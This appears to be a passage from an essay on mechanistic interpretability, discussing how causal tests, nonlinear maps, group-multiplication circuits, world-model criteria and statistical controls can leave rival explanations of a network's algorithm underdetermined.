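Both readings group the number of inputs that are on into coarser categories, while the activation gives the exact number. They compete only because the search limited each neuron to two values.

Two other interpretations on the list use the same neurons and the same cut-offs. They differ only in whether a later neuron computes "A" or "A or B", where A is "not both on" and B is "neither on". Since A is true whenever B is, the two interpretations agree on every input.

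Disagreements about which neurons a circuit uses matter more, because two circuits that each compute XOR perfectly by themselves can still lead us to expect different results when part of the network stops working.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

In the XOR explanations, each variable had its own neuron or group of neurons. In larger networks, several variables may be spread over the same neurons, so researchers often first translate the activations h into new variables φ(h). They change one of these variables, then convert the result back into activations with the inverse map φ⁻¹.

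Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if φ can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then passes the interchange test perfectly in any network, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- At every layer, different inputs produce different activations, so the network never loses information about its input.
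- At every layer, there are some activations that would produce each possible output.
- The network has suitable groups of neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The proof covers edits that use values some input could produce. Because the activations identify the input, φ can assign each new variable the value the algorithm would give it for that input. After an edit, φ⁻¹ can map the variables back to activations that make the network produce the algorithm's answer. The map then performs the computation that we wanted to find in the network. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

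They also trained such maps on real language models. In one task, a sentence introduces two people and says that one of them gave something away, and the model has to name the other. The algorithm they tested has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. With a flexible nonlinear map, this algorithm matched models perfectly even when their weights were still random. Those models couldn't do the task, so they found a match even where the theorem's last assumption fails.

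Passing a causal test is therefore poor evidence for an algorithm unless we limit the maps or demand something more.

### Two accounts of group multiplication

Researchers can also disagree when they study the same network design closely and use much simpler maps. One such dispute concerns networks with one hidden layer that combine permutations, or reorderings, of five things. Given two of the 120 possible permutations, a network has to predict the result of applying one after the other, which is multiplication in the group S₅.

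Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained these networks using representation theory, which assigns each permutation a matrix so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the permutations. If ρ(a) is the matrix for permutation a, the proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up ρ(a) and ρ(b) for the two inputs.
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab), the matrix for the combined permutation.
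3. Score each possible answer c by computing tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)), where c⁻¹ undoes c and tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal.

The score is highest when c is the right answer, because the two matrices then multiply to the identity matrix. In the main network studied, scores from two sets of matrices explained about 85% of the variation in the outputs. Keeping only that part of the outputs reduced the network's error on new examples.

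In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network but found no evidence that it multiplied matrices, except in the simplest case, where each "matrix" is +1 or −1. They found that its neurons instead sort permutations into sets called cosets. For example, one coset contains every permutation that puts item 1 in position 5. A neuron for this coset adds a number for the first permutation to a number for the second, and the numbers cancel exactly when the combined permutation belongs to the coset. There are 25 cosets of this kind, one for each pairing of an item with a position, and together they identify every permutation.

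Much of the evidence for the matrix account also fits the coset account. Stander and colleagues show that the matrix scores should correlate with the number of cosets that ab and c share. In their causal tests, reversing the sign of both numbers in every neuron did no harm, because the two still cancel, while reversing only one reduced accuracy to 0%. These networks normally turn negative totals into zero, which makes some permutations outside a coset look as if they were in it. Using the total's absolute value instead reduced the error, as the coset account predicts.

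*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) repeated these tests on a network to which the coset account could not apply, and the results went in the same direction. Passing the tests was therefore only weak support for the account, though failing them would have counted heavily against it.

Wu and colleagues argue that both teams had found something real but incomplete. Each neuron uses a small set of vectors, and the matrices only rearrange the vectors within that set. For S₅, one such set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's input weights have this form if and only if they fit both earlier descriptions. Their account also explains how the neurons work together, which the earlier ones left unclear.

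Wu and colleagues tested each account by turning it into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. A good account should let the program take shortcuts that a wrong or vague one would not. The program based on their own account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. The one based on the coset account guaranteed nothing for any network, although they accept that their way of turning that account into a program may have been too pessimistic. Their own account also failed for about half of the networks, and on inspection many of these turned out to work somewhat differently. This is strong evidence about how some of the networks multiply permutations, but not all of them.

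### Allowing only simple maps

The most common response to the problem of unrestricted maps is to allow only linear ones. A linear map can't carry out most algorithms by itself, so a good match is better evidence about the network. Results from Sutter and colleagues partly support this. As one language model learned the task about givers, the score with a linear map rose roughly in line with the model's performance, while a flexible map scored almost perfectly from the start.

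But the definition of the causal test doesn't require linear maps, and there is growing evidence that networks store some information nonlinearly. In another experiment, a small network had to determine whether one pair of items matched if and only if another pair did. Linear maps located the intermediate results in the early layers but not in the third, while flexible maps located them in every layer. We can't tell from these scores alone whether the third layer stored the results nonlinearly or the flexible map computed them itself. Linear maps aren't completely reliable either, since they sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy. Sutter and colleagues say they are inclined to favour linear maps here but can't give a formal reason.

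The best reason for allowing only linear maps is probably specific to each network. As with probes, a linear map is a fair test if later layers read the variable through weighted sums. The restriction helps with recodings such as the colour and owner of an Othello disc, but not with linear recodings. For example, if a network stores two players' scores, a linear map can read their total and difference just as easily. Coarse-grainings and correlated proxies may also be linear functions of the activations, so the restriction doesn't reliably exclude them.

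Another response is to require a map to work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues' flexible map worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on sentences with names that weren't in its training data, so the value of this requirement depends on how different the new inputs are.

New inputs are most useful for ruling out correlated proxies, because a researcher can choose cases where the proxy and the target differ. For example, negated statements separate truth from word association. New inputs can also expose a coarse-graining if the network has to use a distinction that the coarse-graining ignores. They cannot separate exact recodings, which carry the same information on every input.

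### Excluding trivial world models

A map can be simple and work on new inputs, yet still tell us little about what the network has done. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "world model", propose criteria to exclude such cases. Let w be a state of the world, α(w) the data it produces, and f(α(w)) the activations that the network computes from the data. The activations contain a world model if a simple map g reads from them a simplified description of the world, φ(w):

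φ(w) = g(f(α(w))).

In Othello-GPT, w could be a board, α(w) the moves that led to it, g a linear probe, and φ(w) a list of which discs are mine and yours. The remaining criteria ask where the description comes from and what it does:

- **Learned.** No equally simple map can read the description directly from the input.
- **Emergent.** No equally simple map can read it from the output, so the task doesn't obviously force the network to compute it.
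- **Causal.** The description helps to determine some aspect of the output. It is causally complete if it determines the whole output.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg say that, under the first criterion, finding a linear map of places in a language model isn't enough to show that the model learned it, because counts of which words appear together already reveal some geography. They also allow a world model to be local, meaning that it works only for some kinds of input, and they suspect that general-purpose systems have only local world models.

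We can apply the first two criteria to the candidates in Othello-GPT, using linear maps throughout.

| Candidate | Learned? | Emergent? |
|---|---|---|
| Which discs are mine and yours | Yes | Yes |
| Legal next moves | Yes | No, the output gives them |
| Which squares players have used | No, the input gives them | Yes |

Black and white discs don't appear in the table because a linear map can't read them well from the activations in the first place.

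These criteria seem to favour "mine and yours" over a coarse-graining and a proxy, but they weren't designed to choose a target. The legal moves fail the criteria because the task requires the network to predict them, yet that is, if anything, a reason to think the network represents them. Similarly, a network can use information even if it was easy to read from the input. The criteria are better for identifying surprising world models than for deciding which of several descriptions is correct.

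### Counting some rivals as equivalent

We could also accept that many explanations pass the tests but argue that some of them are really the same. Sun and Toneva (2026) propose in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that two explanations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

One way to test whether two networks work in the same way is to make variants of each by changing parts that don't affect how it does the task. If the two networks do work in the same way, a variant of the first should be no more similar to the first than the second network is. Similarity is measured by how well a linear map can convert one network's activations into the other's, and back again. The score is close to 1 if the two networks' variants can't be told apart by their similarity, and close to 0 if they always can.

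The method was tested on six algorithms that check whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of the numbers 1 to 10, with 100 networks built for each. Four of the algorithms sort the list, and two use counting to look for duplicates. Scores were high for networks with the same algorithm. Scores averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the method also detected similarity among the sorting algorithms.

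Treating explanations as equivalent is sensible when they differ only in description, as "A" and "A or B" do in the XOR network. But we still need to restrict the maps. Without that restriction, by the theorem of Sutter and colleagues, every network that met the theorem's assumptions would implement every algorithm for its task, so all those algorithms would count as equivalent.

Anyone using the method also needs to know which parts of a network they can safely change. If several circuits can each explain the same behaviour, as Méloux and colleagues found, different choices of circuit would produce different variants.

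With linear similarity, the method could often distinguish between rival targets that affect what a network stores. The activations of a network that stored only the legal moves wouldn't contain enough information to reconstruct those of one that stored the whole board, and a linear map couldn't convert discs stored by owner into discs stored by colour. The method could distinguish a target from a correlated proxy only if tracking them produced different activations.

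### Treating explanations as statistical estimates

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because a standard analysis didn't correct for the number of comparisons, it found activity that seemed to predict the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. In one demonstration, a probe could partly predict whether film reviews were positive from the activations of a language model with random weights.

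One proposal treats an explanation as a simplified model fitted to a network, like any other statistical model. Researchers would state in advance which questions the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure errors. They would also report their uncertainty and repeat the analysis on comparison networks, such as copies with random weights or copies from partway through training. Testing copies with random weights would have shown at once that the flexible maps of Sutter and colleagues worked as well on untrained language models as on trained ones.

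*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also separates two reasons why several explanations may fit. One is underspecification, where the observations are too limited to distinguish between explanations. This is common with probes, and the remedy is to restrict the explanations we allow. The other is overdetermination, where the network contains several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour alone. It may then be a mistake to look for a single correct circuit. More targeted interventions, such as disabling the mechanisms separately and together, could show what each contributes.

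Comparing a trained network with a random one can't settle which of two explanations is right if both fit the trained network better than the random one. A colour and an owner could both pass this test, as could a target and its proxy. The statistical approach helps only if the researcher tests something on which the explanations differ. For a coarse-graining, that could be whether the network treats two states differently when the coarser description merges them. For a recoding, it could be which version a later layer uses.

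### Which algorithm runs, and what its variables are about

Most of these disputes are about which algorithm a network runs. In the dispute over S₅, for example, both teams agreed that the network's inputs were permutations but disagreed about the steps between input and output. In the other kind of underdetermination, we could know every step of the algorithm but not what its variables represent.

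Wu and colleagues studied networks trained to combine permutations of four things, and found vectors inside them arranged like the corners of a tetrahedron. The 24 permutations combine in the same way as the 24 rotations and reflections of a tetrahedron, which rearrange its four corners. They also combine like the 24 rotations of a cube, because each rotation rearranges the cube's four long diagonals differently. The vectors therefore don't show that the network represents tetrahedra any more than it represents four books on a shelf. Even a complete proof of how the network combines permutations would apply equally to the books, the cube and the tetrahedron.

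None of the replies above excludes isomorphic copies like these by looking inside the network. Changing what the variables are about changes neither the maps nor the results of any edit or statistical comparison. The same is true of the definition of a world model that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give. In the earlier example of a panel of lamps that behaves like an Othello board, let i(l) be the board that matches a panel l. Substituting i(l) for w in the equation gives

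φ(i(l)) = g(f(α(i(l)))),

so the activations relate to the lamps exactly as they relate to the board. Their definition can exclude the lamps only because it requires w to be the world that actually produced the data. That is a fact about the network's causes, and no intervention on its activations could reveal it.

Knowing the algorithm settles some questions about what a network's internal structure represents. If we knew whether Othello-GPT computed and used the colours of discs, their owners or only the legal moves, we could often rule out a recoding or a coarse-graining. We could also rule out a proxy that needed a different calculation, such as a record of moves that ignores flips.

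A proxy is harder to rule out when the network would do the same calculation whether it represented the proxy or the thing the proxy stands in for. A language model would turn "Poland" into "Warsaw" with the same operations whether its vectors were about the capital or about what people write. To decide which, we would need facts about the model's training or success as well as its algorithm.

In *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) study when training makes a network recover the hidden variables behind its data. Earlier work had shown that the data alone can't identify these variables, because other sets of variables would produce exactly the same data. Zhang and colleagues add the assumption that networks prefer simple functions. Recovering the hidden variables first is never simpler than solving a single task directly, but it can be simpler overall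 when many tasks depend on the same variables, because the network only has to recover them once. They prove that the variables are identifiable in the many-task case under certain conditions.

This could help explain why Othello-GPT computes discs. We could count predicting whether a move is legal on each of the 60 squares as a separate task, with all of these tasks depending on the same board. A preference for simplicity could also favour describing discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, since the rule for a legal move then doesn't need to mention whose turn it is. But the theorem assumes a particular set of hidden variables and only addresses whether the network recovers them. The proof would be the same if we named those variables after lamps instead of discs.
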